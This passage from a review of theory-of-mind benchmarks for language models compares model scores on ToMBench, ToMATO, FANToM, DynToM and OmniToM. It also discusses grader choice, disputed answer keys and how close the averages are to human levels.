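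Part of the problem is the length of the text. In versions with seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered only 26% of questions about the change from the third scene to the fourth. When the researchers deleted every scene after the fourth, its accuracy on the same change rose to 47%, which is still well short of a good score. The later scenes contained nothing needed to answer the questions, so the extra text must have lowered its accuracy.

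DynToM's answers can be debatable too. In Angela's case, the listed change is from "concern" to "growing concern and worried", and one of the options marked wrong is that her emotion did not change. A person could reasonably describe her as concerned both times. Overall, people disagreed with the listed answers on more than a fifth of the questions.

### Listing every belief in a story

Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but still be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob doesn't know about the move, so he should think that Alice also believes the ball is in the box. Asking only where Bob will look can't reveal this error.

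*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors by having models write out the beliefs in 895 ToMBench stories. In the first stage, a model lists the facts of the story, what each character believes about them, and what the characters believe about one another's beliefs. GPT-5 compares this list with a reference list. The score is F1, as in OpenToM, so a model loses points for wrong entries and for missing ones.

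In the second stage, the model receives the reference beliefs and labels each one for seven properties: how deeply nested it is, whether it is true, who has access to the information, whether the text states it, what it is about, how the character came to hold it, and whether something such as deception affects it. The table's last column gives scores on ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories.

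| Model | Listing beliefs (F1) | Labelling beliefs | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0 | 78.5% | 54.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.5 | 81.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 86.0% | 77.3% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 53.5 | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 79.6% | 71.3% |

Models answered questions about the facts of a story much more accurately than questions about the characters' beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.5 on facts and 52.9 on first-order beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases where a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing about an event.

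The best labelling score, 86%, is less impressive given that always choosing the most common label would average about 57% across the seven kinds of label. For the label about deception and other special circumstances, this strategy would score 91.5%, and the best model scored only 93.0%. Models did worst at identifying who had access to the information, with a best score of 74.6%. In the false-belief stories, where the answer depends on who had access, most of the larger models got between 54% and 63% of these labels right.

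An F1 of 61.6 is better than it looks, however, because the reference lists were written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 21 stories that people had annotated, Claude's lists scored an F1 of 72.9 against the human lists. F1 is the same whichever list counts as the reference, so a careful person's list would presumably score only about 73 against Claude's. The tested models also got a less detailed prompt than Claude did, with no examples.

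Listing beliefs seems to be partly a separate skill, since Gemma ranked second at it but got barely half of the ordinary questions right. A model may produce a poor list because it misunderstood the characters or because it chose different beliefs to mention. Wrong entries, such as a claim that an absent character knows what happened, are much better evidence of misunderstanding than missing entries.

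### Machine-written questions and machine graders

The choice of grader can change a score more than the choice of model. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the grader, F1 scores rose by 14 to 19 points. GPT-5 had agreed with human judges 88% of the time, compared with 76% for Llama, so its lower scores are probably more accurate. The order of the models hardly changed, so the differences between models are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

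Several of these benchmarks also use machine-written answers, which people may disagree with. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) had 510 people rate 600 items from BigToM, whose stories a language model filled in from templates. Average agreement was 94% when people had to work out a false belief from what a character had seen, but 68% when they had to infer a true belief from an action. The items with low agreement often had incoherent stories or debatable options. The researchers used only items with more than 90% agreement in their own experiments.

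Questions written by hand can still have flaws. Shinoda and colleagues measured how many words in the answer options were significantly more or less common in correct answers, since a model could use such words as a shortcut. They found 1.2% in ToMATO, 4.5% in FANToM and 6.0% in ToMBench, the only one of the three written by people. Agreement on ToMBench's answers reached 99.4%, but only after its writers discussed and revised the ones they disagreed about. The students who later took the test got just 70% of the persuasion questions right.

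Disagreement between experts doesn't explain all the models' errors. *CogToM* (2026) compares model accuracy with how often two experts chose the same answer. On most tasks the two figures were close, so models struggled most where the experts disagreed. But on some tasks the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while models averaged between 30% and 80% accuracy. On a few, the experts always agreed and models scored below 30%.

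Tests built on real conversations would avoid some of the odd scenes that language models write. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists several such benchmarks, including *DialToM*, which draws on recorded counselling, emotional support and persuasion. But there is no record of what the speakers were thinking, so someone still has to judge the answers. *DialToM* used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare 50 pairs of written explanations by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude rated Gemini's higher because Gemini checked each option against more of the person's mental states.

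### How much room is left?

Average scores on ToMBench and ToMATO are approaching saturation. o3 scored 81.8% on ToMBench, where people scored about 86%, and GPT-4o scored 82.2% on ToMATO, where people scored 87.3%. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which could plausibly match or pass people on these averages. Some of the remaining errors may also be disagreements with the answer key, and better models would not necessarily make fewer of those.

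Published scores for newer models don't settle the matter. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on parts of both benchmarks, and it scored 73.8% on ToMBench and 81.9% on ToMATO. But in the same study GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% and 81.6%, compared with about 59% and 56% in the original papers. For ToMBench, both studies used the same version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released before the benchmark existed, so the difference must come from the selection of questions or the prompt rather than from memorised answers. On ToMATO, GPT-3.5 originally scored no higher than 69.8% on any group of questions, so an easier mix of mental states can't fully explain its higher score.

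FANToM's strict score leaves more room for improvement, since the best model in the 2026 rerun scored about 20 points below people. DynToM may too, but its published scores stop at GPT-4o. Both tests become much easier if a model gets credit for each answer separately or has to handle only one scene.
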